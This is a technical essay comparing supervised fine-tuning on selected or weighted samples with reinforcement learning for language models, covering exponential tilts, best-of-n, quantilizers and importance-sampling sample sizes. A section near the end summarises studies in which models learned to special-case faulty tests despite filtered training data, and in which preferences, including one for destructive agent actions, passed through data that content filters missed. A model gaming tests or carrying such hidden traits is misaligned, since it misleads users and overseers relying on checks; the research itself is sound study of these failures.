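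In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the same analysis to Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies the loss on each example by the model's current probability of producing it. They show that this is equivalent to a particular choice of q, with a tighter bound than plain SFT. However, examples the model already favours get more weight, which makes them more likely and increases their weight further. In their tests on medical questions, the model drifted far from the base policy. They counter this with a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π), which has its arguments in the SFT order.

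### The same first step, then different ones

Suppose that filtered SFT starts from the same model that generated its data. With 0/1 rewards, its expected gradient, averaged over all the sampled answers including the discarded ones, is

Σ π₀(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The policy gradient is Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y). Before the first update π = π₀, so it is identical to the supervised gradient. In the four-answer example, both raise answer 3's logit three times as much as answer 4's. With several prompts, the two match only if supervised training keeps every correct sample. Keeping a fixed number of correct answers per prompt would give hard prompts more influence than they have in the policy gradient.

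With 0/1 rewards, exponential weights also give a first step in the same direction. Subtracting the average weight of 1 from the weights 0.44 and 3.24 leaves −0.56 and 2.24, which are 2.8 times the advantages −0.2 and 0.8.

After the first update, the policy gradient requires samples from the new policy, while SFT goes on using the old ones. Suppose training has reached the policy 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20. The two gradients for the logits are now:

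| Answer | Filtered SFT on the original samples | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| 2 (wrong) | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| 3 (correct, common) | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 4 (correct, rare) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Filtered SFT now raises answer 3's logit nine times as much as answer 4's, because the dataset still contains them in a 3:1 ratio. The policy gradient raises it only 1.5 times as much. Filtered SFT converges on probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for correct answers 3 and 4, while the unpenalised policy gradient, starting from the base policy, gives answer 3 almost all the probability.

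*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) puts the gradients of SFT, PPO and GRPO in a common form, an advantage multiplied by ∇π and divided by a probability. SFT divides by the probability under the current policy, π, while PPO and GRPO divide by the probability under the policy that generated the samples, π_old. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, PPO and GRPO multiply each answer's ∇log π by π/π_old, and SFT leaves that factor out. The factor is 1 at the first step. Later, it reweights old samples to match the new policy, as q/π₀ does in importance-weighted SFT, until clipping takes effect.

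An experiment on reusing samples fits this account. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) trained models to give short answers and varied the number of gradient updates on each batch of samples. PPO did about as well with eight updates as with one. Best-of-N training, which runs SFT on the highest-scoring of several samples, improved with a second update, but the paper reports that too much reuse can hurt it. The paper suggests that likelihood training on old samples keeps the model close to the policy that generated them, whereas PPO corrects for the samples coming from an earlier policy.

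*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a related reason. SFT on positive examples alone is stable because its loss has a finite minimum, but it can progress only so far before the model has to generate new samples. Simply adding negative examples would remove that limit but also make training unstable, because a policy can lower the log-probability of a bad answer indefinitely.

We can also rewrite SFT on someone else's answers as RL. For a single expert answer y*, *GFT* (2026) obtains the SFT gradient from a policy gradient whose reward, 1 for y* and 0 for every other answer, is multiplied by 1/π(y). It concludes that SFT is a degenerate form of RL with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. But the variance would arise only if we estimated this gradient by sampling answers from the model, whereas SFT computes ∇log π(y*) directly from the given y*.

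### Do the updates agree in a real model?

Fan compared the update directions of PPO, GRPO and reward-weighted SFT on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, giving each method the same sampling budget. Fan measured the cosine between pairs of updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison covered two conditions, one with the sampling distribution kept anchored to the reference model and one without that anchoring.

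| Sampling | Seed | PPO and GRPO | GRPO and weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | 42 | 1.000 | 0.203 |
| Anchored | 43 | 1.000 | 0.106 |
| Anchored | 44 | 1.000 | 0.203 |
| Unanchored | 42 | 0.107 | 0.441 |
| Unanchored | 43 | 0.219 | −0.477 |
| Unanchored | 44 | 0.358 | −0.430 |

With anchored sampling, PPO and GRPO made the same update. This is expected when the samples come from the current policy or one very close to it, because the probability ratios are then near 1 and clipping has no effect. The match is little evidence that the two methods would end at the same policy. The GRPO and weighted SFT updates had a small cosine similarity, though it was much further from zero than it would be for two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions. Without anchoring, PPO and GRPO mostly diverged, and in two of the three runs weighted SFT moved partly against GRPO.

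Fan attributes the low agreement to the granularity of the training signal, which is per token for weighted SFT and per answer for GRPO. This explanation is doubtful for the loss derived above, which gives every token in an answer the same weight. Sampling noise may explain more. GRPO's advantages for a prompt sum to zero, while the SFT weights are all positive and average 1. This nonzero average doesn't change the expected gradient, but in a finite batch it adds a random push towards the answers the model sampled.

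A rough calculation suggests that this effect is large. If the gradients of different answers were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two updates in the four-answer example would be about 0.75, even though their expected directions are identical. Prompts on which every sample gets the same reward lower the cosine further, because they add nothing to GRPO's update and only noise to the weighted SFT update. If 98% of prompts were like this, the cosine would be about 0.16.

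Fan measured only the last two layers of one model, and claims that the methods have equivalent targets and forms of update, but does not claim that their update directions are equivalent. Fan also treats PPO as approximately minimising KL(target ‖ model), but regularised RL minimises KL(model ‖ target), so the two objectives match only when the model is at or close to the target.

A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out a shared target, just as plain and natural policy gradients take different paths to the same optimum when β is positive. But a shared target determines where training ends only if training converges and the model can represent that target. Runs that stop earlier can produce quite different models, even with the same rewards and β. A direct test would train one model with each method until it stops changing, then compare the probabilities the two models give to the same answers.

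## What distribution does each way of selecting data teach?

Weighted SFT keeps every sampled answer and varies how much each one counts. Selection is simpler, because an answer either enters the training set or doesn't, and ordinary SFT then copies the distribution of the answers that remain. If a rule keeps answer y with probability a(y), the target distribution is

π(y) = π₀(y) a(y) / Σ π₀(y′) a(y′)

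When a(y) depends only on the reward, answers with equal rewards keep their base proportions. With 0/1 rewards, the rule can therefore change only the odds of success. On a single prompt, any such rule that favours correct answers produces an exponential tilt at some value of β. The table shows this for four common rules, applied to the four-answer example.

| Rule | 1 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 3 (correct, common) | 4 (correct, rare) | KL from base | β of the matching tilt |
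|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only correct answers | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.609 | limit at 0 |
| Best of 4 samples | 0.256 | 0.154 | 0.443 | 0.148 | 0.365 | 0.57 |
| Accept-reject at β = 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.487 | 0.162 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| Keep the top 40% | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.72 |

The rules behave less alike when rewards are graded or random, or when one model trains on many prompts.

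### Keeping only the correct answers

Filtered SFT on the base policy's own samples teaches the base policy's distribution conditioned on success, which is the small-β limit of the exponential tilt. If the base policy succeeds with probability p, the KL divergence of this conditioned distribution from the base is −log p, which is log 5 in the example.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, writes the same target for single tokens. If s is the text so far and a the next token, then

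π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

where both success rates assume that the base policy writes the rest. A token that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3 becomes one and a half times as likely.

Russo proves that this update solves an optimisation problem of its own. It gives the largest first-order improvement in success for a limited chi-squared divergence from the base, defined as

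χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(y) ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )²

The limit follows from how much the success rate varies between the base policy's actions, so the user doesn't choose it. When each action is a whole answer, the divergence also equals the relative gain in success. In the example, success rises from 0.2 to 1, so both equal (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4.

The relation is useful for diagnosis when success depends partly on luck. Russo's example has two levers that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a base policy that pulls each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of pulling them only to 0.495 and 0.505, which closes 1% of the gap to always pulling the better lever. Each further round multiplies the odds of pulling the better lever by 0.505/0.495, so the policy would need 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*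 (2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy could take.

When rewards are graded, someone has to define success. Russo's faithful version scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each answer with probability equal to its reward. The target distribution is then π₀(y)r(y) divided by the average reward. This multiplies the base policy's odds of an answer with reward 1 over one with reward 0.5 by only 2, while the exponential tilt at β = 0.1 multiplies them by about 148.

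Keeping only results above a threshold separates options more sharply, but it can favour volatile ones. Russo simulates 100 options. One reliably earns about 0.9, and the rest average 0.5 with results near both extremes. At a threshold of 0.8, the good option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. At 0.99, the good option passes 1.5% of the time and the volatile one about 6%, so training on the results that pass makes the policy worse. The same could happen with language models if the score depends on a noisy grader or an unpredictable user.

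### Accepting answers at random

To get the exact tilt from selection, we have to keep some of the worse answers. Let M be the highest possible reward, and accept each sampled answer with probability

a(y) = exp( (r(y) − M)/β )

Substituting this into the formula for the target gives π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), because the constant factor exp(−M/β) cancels in the normalisation. Statisticians call the method rejection sampling, which is confusing here because "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" usually means keeping only correct answers.

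In the example with β = 0.5, we accept every correct answer and each wrong one with probability exp(−2) = 0.135. Out of 1,000 samples, we accept about 308, of which 200 are correct, so the success rate is 0.649, the same as the target's. Weighted SFT would use all 1,000 samples, each weighted in proportion to its acceptance probability.

If we set M too high, the target distribution stays the same but we accept fewer answers. Suppose a flaw in the scoring gives one very rare wrong answer 2 points. Raising M from 1 to 2 to allow for it divides the chance of accepting any other answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. If we set M too low, answers that score above it would need an acceptance probability greater than one. We can at most accept them every time, which amounts to capping the reward at M.

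### Top fractions and best-of-n

Another common rule keeps the top fraction q of answers by score. The target is then the base policy restricted to those answers, with each one's probability divided by q. Jessica Taylor proposed choosing actions this way in 2016, under the name "quantilizer", as a safer alternative to maximising a score. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, so the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The truncated policy has the highest average score of any policy that respects this cap, while the exponential tilt has the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the base policy.

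Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, choosing at random between ties. With 0/1 rewards, it fails only if all n answers are wrong, so the success rate becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 4 and p = 0.20, this is 0.590. The odds rise by a factor of 5.77, which corresponds to β = 1/log 5.77 = 0.57. On other prompts, the same n corresponds to a different β:

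| Base success | Best-of-4 success | Matching β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.078 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.590 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.938 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.14 |

Best-of-n therefore tilts easy prompts more strongly than hard ones. On very hard prompts, the matching β approaches 1/log 4 = 0.72, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this bound in its proofs.

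#### Graded scores

If no two answers have the same score, we can describe each answer by its percentile u, the share of base-policy answers that score below it. Best-of-n multiplies the base probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, which is

n exp( (n − 1) log u )

Best-of-n is an exact exponential tilt with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes it as a tilt by rank. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that it is also a tilt by the original reward if and only if that reward is a linear function of log u. Few real reward distributions are likely to meet this condition exactly.

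Many rules are close enough that the difference is small. The table compares four rules when the reward is the percentile itself. Each is set so that the average kept answer is at the 80th percentile, which means that kept answers beat a fresh base-policy answer 80% of the time on average.

| Rule | KL from base | Largest increase in any answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.21 | 0.617 | 4.8× |
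| Best-of-Poisson, 4.7 samples on average | 0.618 | 4.7× |
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 4× |
| Top 40% | 0.916 | 2.5× |

Best-of-Poisson is a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces it and calculates that, for percentile rewards, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilt's at the same average reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that ordinary best-of-n also achieves close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

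The match is looser for other reward distributions. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03 standard deviations with a KL divergence from the base of 0.636 nats, while a tilt could achieve the same increase with 0.530. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if best-of-n is no further from the base than the tilt is, then KL(best-of-n ‖ tilt) is at most the difference between the tilt's average reward and best-of-n's, divided by β. For best-of-4 with normal rewards, this bound is about 0.11 nats.

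The figure of 0.636 nats comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that several earlier papers treated this formula as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but it is only an upper bound because ties make the true value smaller. In the four-answer example, the true divergence for best-of-4 is 0.365 nats, and it cannot exceed log 5 for any n.

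There are proofs that best-of-n and the tilt become equivalent for long answers, but they assume conditions far from practice. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) assumes that the tokens are independent and their rewards add up. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to tokens that depend on the preceding ones. For an answer of m tokens, both take n = exp(mδ), where δ is the allowed divergence per token. With 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.1, n would be about 10⁴³. Both results also concern the gap per token, so the gap for the whole answer could still grow.

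A version called soft best-of-n chooses among the n samples with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). It approaches the exact tilt as n grows. If we estimate Z(x) in weighted SFT from the same K answers that we train on, the weighted data have, on average, the distribution of soft best-of-K. In the four-answer example with β = 0.5 and K = 8, that distribution has a success rate of 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the exact tilt.

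#### When the score is wrong

One advantage of rank-based rules over the tilt is that they ignore how large an erroneous score is. In the earlier example with one rare, overrated wrong answer, true success peaked at 78% under the exponential tilt. Under best-of-n, it reaches 97% at n = 24, because the overrated answer is selected only when it is among the samples. Keeping the top 20% gives 99.5%.

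Stronger selection still fails eventually. At n = 1,000 the flawed answer usually turns up, and true success falls to 37%. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and some similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They use this to find the n at which true quality peaks, given a set of answers with both proxy and true scores.

### How much each prompt counts

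So far each prompt has had its own target. A training set pools the selected answers from thousands of prompts, and filtering changes how often each prompt appears in it. With 64 samples per prompt, a prompt that the base policy solves half the time contributes 32 correct answers on average. A prompt that it solves 1% of the time contributes 0.64, so the easier prompt gets 50 times the weight.

If the model could fit every prompt separately, this would affect only the speed of learning. With shared parameters and limited training, it also affects which prompts the model ends up doing well on.

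On the pooled data, filtered SFT starts out along the policy gradient, which raises average success. Averaging the gradient within each prompt first, so that every prompt counts equally, gives the gradient of average log success instead. For a prompt with success rate p, the two are related by

∇ log p = ∇p / p

Raising the probability p of a correct answer to a prompt x from 1% to 2% increases log p as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues prove in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that ∇log p equals the average of ∇log π(y | x) over correct answers alone. Filtered SFT follows this same gradient on x at the start of training.

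With a finite number of samples, some prompts yield no correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues show that averaging over the correct answers among N samples, or using zero if there are none, multiplies ∇p by (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p instead of 1/p. The table shows the resulting change in the log-odds of success when each prompt has its own single logit.

| Weighting | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct answers pooled | 0.25 | 0.01 |
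| Average per prompt, 64 samples | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Exact log success | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Tajwar and colleagues tested the two objectives on image classification, where log success is the usual training loss and can be computed exactly. Ordinary policy gradient made little progress from its low initial success rate, even with 1,024 samples per image. Changing the weighting by averaging over the successes brought results close to those of training on the exact loss, given enough samples.

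Log success still isn't the better objective for every dataset. It gives the most weight to prompts the model almost always fails, and the model may be failing some of those because the stored solution is wrong. If the goal is to raise average success, following the pooled gradient also raises it fastest at first.

Other selection rules also weight prompts implicitly. Best-of-n keeps one answer per prompt, so all prompts count equally, but many of the answers kept for hard prompts are wrong. Accept-reject keeps a number of answers for each prompt in proportion to its normaliser, Z(x). *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* describes the general problem: a tilt over a pooled set of items matches the separate tilts for each prompt only if every prompt has the same normaliser. A single top-10% cut across all prompts also has this problem, since prompts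 whose answers all score low may disappear from the data.

### Answers from another source

Many SFT datasets contain answers written by experts or by a stronger model. SFT on them trains the model toward that source's distribution q. Keeping only the successful answers changes the target to q conditioned on success, and weighting the answers by exp(r/β) changes it to an exponential tilt of q. Neither target is a tilt of the base policy by the task's reward.

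Suppose an expert gives answer 4 to the example problem nine times out of ten and answer 3 otherwise. Both answers are correct, so filtering changes nothing, and SFT teaches probabilities of 0.1 for answer 3 and 0.9 for answer 4. The base policy conditioned on success has 0.75 and 0.25. The success rate is the same, but the divergence from the base is 2.56 nats instead of 1.61. However, the expert can also supply correct answers that the base policy would never produce, and selecting from the base policy's samples cannot.

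Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, propose a compromise for SFT that precedes an RL stage. They treat the expert's token at each position as having a reward of 1 and all other tokens as having 0, and train the model towards the exponential tilt of the base policy for that reward:

π(a) = π₀(a) exp( 1[a = expert's token]/β ) / Z

The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All other tokens keep their base proportions relative to each other. As β goes to zero, the expert's token gets all the probability, and the loss becomes the ordinary SFT loss.

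They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO on another 10,000. The scores below were measured after RL and averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| SFT method before RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 55.06 | 34.12 |
| Expert's token mixed with 1% of the base policy | 55.45 | 34.19 |
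| GIFT | 59.55 | 39.07 |

Before RL, the GIFT version of Qwen scored slightly lower than the ordinary version on a single attempt (46.1% against 46.6%), but it solved more problems when given eight attempts at each (63.2% against 58.0%). Zhao and colleagues conclude that GIFT preserves alternatives for RL to explore. The two Llama versions differed by less than a percentage point at eight attempts, so this explanation fits Qwen better than Llama.

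The settings also make the mechanism less clear. The paper sets 1/β to 20 for Qwen and 10 for Llama, so β is 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the expert's token by about 22,000. This raises a token with a base probability of 1% to 99.6%, but one with a base probability of one in a million to only 2%. At β = 0.05, even the one-in-a-million token rises to 99.8%. On Qwen, the target is therefore almost the same as in ordinary SFT, except where the base model gave the expert's token a probability near zero. If the target explains the gain, most of the gain must come from those tokens.

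Changing the loss and changing the data are both ways of setting the target distribution that the model is trained towards. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) show how to work out the target that any token-level loss implies, by subtracting the loss's gradient with respect to the logits from the model's current probabilities. If a loss gives an example a weight w between 0 and 1, the target is a mixture of the example's token, with weight w, and the model's current distribution, with weight 1 − w. A low weight therefore keeps the target close to the model's current distribution but doesn't provide a better token to learn.

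### Traits that the score doesn't measure

A selection rule can only remove traits that its score measures. If the score doesn't measure a trait, that trait is as common among the kept answers as among all the passing answers that the sampling policy produces. This matters most when the sampling policy differs from the base policy, for example because the model had extra instructions when it wrote the data.

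*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) studies such a case. GPT-4o-mini received coding problems, each with one incorrect test case among its tests, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case as an exception. The instructions urged the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time. The experimenters sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked the result with an automated judge and by hand. They then removed the instruction to pass the tests and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples.

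After fine-tuning, the model special-cased more often on new problems of the same kind. A control trained on its honest answers with the instruction left in did so less often. The filter had checked the final programs but not the reasoning before them. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong.

The target distribution for this dataset contains no special-casing, so a model that matched it exactly would not cheat on such problems. With only 146 examples, the model seems to have learned the test-focused reasoning more readily than the honest conclusions. The effect also depended on the starting model. The same data increased special-casing in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already special-cased often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more special-casing than leaving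 it in.

#### Subliminal learning

A careful reader could have found the problem in the reasoning in that experiment, but *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, reports a case where a reader would find nothing. The experimenters told a model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the results after discarding outputs that referred to the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter removed 23–38% of the number data. The new model still named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

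The target distribution covers only number sequences, so the preference must be transmitted through parameters that affect both the numbers and the answers about animals. A preference for owls slightly changes the numbers that the model writes, and the update that reproduces those numbers also changes its answers about animals.

Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary prose. Their teacher model paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and they kept only the paraphrases that an automated judge scored above 0.95 for fidelity. Training on these paraphrases raised a model's preference for dolphins by 19 points, compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The increase was 18 points when the original sentences criticised dolphins. The effect was much weaker for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

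Subliminal learning may depend on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Transfer was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, one Qwen model named wolves 9% of the time. Afterwards, it named them 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% with an empty one. But LoRA is a common method, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which also uses it, found some transfer in every task it tested. The strength varied greatly between traits.

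Stricter content filters haven't reliably helped. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studies a preference for destructive actions passed on through the records of an AI agent's work. After a keyword filter, a second model checked the remaining 1,200 records and removed one. The transfer rate was 36% before and 42% afterwards, though results varied widely between runs.

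*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used gradients rather than content to estimate how much each piece of data contributed to the trait. In one Qwen model, the 10% of tokens with the highest estimates were enough to reproduce the full preference for dogs. The method worked less well for elephants, and ranking whole examples was almost useless on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The method also requires knowing which trait to look for.

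Selection can teach a trait even when no model biased toward that trait wrote the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) starts from 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It scores each pair by how much an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, increases a small model's preference for the preferred answer over the rejected one. Training other models with DPO on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made all of them more sycophantic than training on a random subset did.

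## How far can one round of selected data move the model?

A model can learn the target distribution from a single batch of base-policy samples only if the batch contains enough of the answers that are likely under the target. Much of the batch is useful if the base policy often succeeds. But if it rarely succeeds, the batch may contain no correct answers, and weighting or filtering the samples cannot add any.

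### Effective sample size

Weighted SFT gives some samples far more influence than others. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision:

ESS = ( Σ wᵢ )² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of sample i. The ESS equals N when all N weights are equal, and 1 when one sample has all the weight. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, 1,000 samples contain about 800 wrong answers with weight 0.44 and 200 correct ones with weight 3.24. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,259, so the ESS is 1,000²/2,259 = 443, or 0.44N.

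Filtered SFT gives every correct answer the same weight and discards the rest, so its ESS is the number of correct samples. The table compares the two methods on the four-answer prompt and on a prompt that the base policy solves once in a thousand attempts.

| Base success | Target | ESS | exp(KL from base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Tilt at β = 0.5 | 0.44N | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | Correct answers only | N/5 | 5 |
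| 0.001 | Tilt at β = 0.1 | N/915 | 620 |
| 0.001 | Correct answers only | N/1,000 | 1,000 |

On the harder prompt, 1,000 samples contain one correct answer on average, but 37% of such batches contain none. For a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, we need 0.999ᴺ = 0.05, so N is about 3,000. Even then, a single correct answer can't show how the target divides its probability among different correct answers.

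### The exp(KL) rule

The last column of the table comes from a general result. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that estimating averages under one distribution from weighted samples of another takes roughly exp(KL) samples. In this case, KL is KL(π* ‖ π₀), the divergence of the target from the base policy. Let w(y) = π*(y)/π₀(y). With exp(KL + t) samples, the expected error in the average of any quantity f is at most

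‖f‖ · ( exp(−t/4) + 2 √P( log w(y) > KL + t/2 ) )

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f and P is a probability under the target. If log w(y) varies little between the target's answers, the error becomes small once the batch is well above exp(KL). Well below exp(KL), the batch usually misses the answers with large weights, so the average weight comes out far below its true value of 1. Essentially the same rule holds when we estimate the normaliser from the same samples, as DRIFT does.

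For filtered SFT, KL = −log p, so the rule gives 1/p samples. Estimating a small success rate p to within a given percentage also requires well over 1/p samples. This is a case of the rare-event problem in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026).

Long answers can make the divergence very large. Suppose an answer has 100 independent choices. The base policy gets each one right half the time, and the reward is the number of right choices. At β = 1.18, the target gets each one right 70% of the time. Each choice contributes 0.082 nats, so the total is 8.2 nats and the rule gives about 3,700 samples. With 1,000 choices, the total is 82 nats and the rule gives more than 10³⁵ samples.

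Chatterjee and Diaconis use examples like this, with any number of choices, to show that a sample size based on the variance can be much larger than necessary. The ESS, like the variance, depends on squared weights. With 100 choices it is N divided by 2.8 million, because a few extremely rare answers have enormous weights. The exp(KL) figure is rough here, since log w(y) has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, a factor of about 50.

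With 0/1 rewards, the divergence can't exceed −log p, however long the answer is. But p, the base policy's success rate, is often smaller for problems that need more steps. If a solution takes 100 steps and the base policy gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 38,000 attempts.

The rule applies to one prompt at a time and to the hardest quantity to estimate. A network that trains on thousands of prompts can do better, because what it learns on one prompt can help on another.

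A batch that is too small can also have a high ESS. At β = 0.1, the target for the one-in-a-thousand prompt is correct 96% of the time. But a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only wrong answers, all with the same weight, and the formula then gives an ESS of 100. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common check based on the sample variance has a similar flaw. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but they also give a similar counterexample to that check, in which half the target's probability lies on one answer that the sampler rarely produces.

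### Several small steps

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that one can either draw more samples or reduce the divergence by tempering, which moves through intermediate distributions. For language models, tempering means sampling from the current model, training it towards a slightly stronger tilt, and then sampling from the new model.

Since tilts compound, ten rounds at β = 11.8 lead to the same target as one round at β = 1.18. Near the base policy, the divergence grows with the square of the tilt, so a tenth of the tilt produces about a hundredth of the divergence. In the 100-choice example, each round moves the policy at most 0.09 nats and keeps an ESS of at least 0.83N. This assumes every round reaches its intermediate target.

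In *Discrete Tilt Matching*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a masked diffusion language model, which starts with a blank answer and fills in the tokens in a flexible order. They argue that reweighting samples from the original model in one step usually fails, because high-variance weights make the model collapse onto a few answers. They instead train in phases. In each phase, they freeze the current model, sample answers from it, weight each answer by exp(hr) and train on the weighted answers, which raises 1/β by h. The trained model becomes the frozen model for the next phase.

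They also reduce the noise in each phase. Plain weighted SFT pulls the model towards every answer it samples, including bad ones. Their version gives the sampled answer a weight of only exp(hr) − 1 and the frozen model's own predictions the remaining weight of 1, so an answer with zero reward does not pull the model towards itself.

In one test, the model had to find paths through a maze and earned more reward for staying away from the centre. With equal compute, steps of h = 2.5 combined with the noise reduction gave higher rewards and more varied paths. With h = 7.5, or without the noise reduction, most answers became nearly identical.

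Smaller steps weren't always better. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Chen and colleagues tried h = 1.5, 3, 6 and 12, and 6 worked best. They explain that very small steps let the errors of each phase accumulate. Their method raised accuracy on Countdown from 17% to 81%. The strongest RL method they tested reached 71%, but it did better than their method on two mathematics benchmarks.

Small steps don't help if the model never samples a success, because all the answers then have the same reward and neither SFT nor GRPO has a basis for favouring one over another. At a success rate of 0.001, eight samples have a 0.8% chance of including a correct answer. If the model doesn't change, even 100 such rounds have only a 55% chance of producing at least one.

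*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) notes that progress on easier prompts may transfer to harder ones. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, so it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. It solves three-step problems 12.5% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If training on those raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time. Both RL and repeated rounds of SFT can make use of this transfer.

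### Does RL reach beyond the base model?

RL samples from the current policy after each update, so the exp(KL) rule for a single batch doesn't limit it. But RL also depends on sampling correct answers. The usual test of whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For a prompt with success rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is also the success rate of best-of-k.

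A prompt with p = 0.001 has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,000 of 63%. If training raised the success rate on every prompt, the trained model would have a higher pass@k than the base model at every k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The table follows one GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with percentages for problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

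| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 when given many attempts. The RL model solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

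A model can guess a numerical answer if it tries often enough, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on hard problems from the GSM8K benchmark. For 24 of the 25 that the base model solved, at least one sampled solution was sound. The pattern also held for code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Raising the RL model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap.

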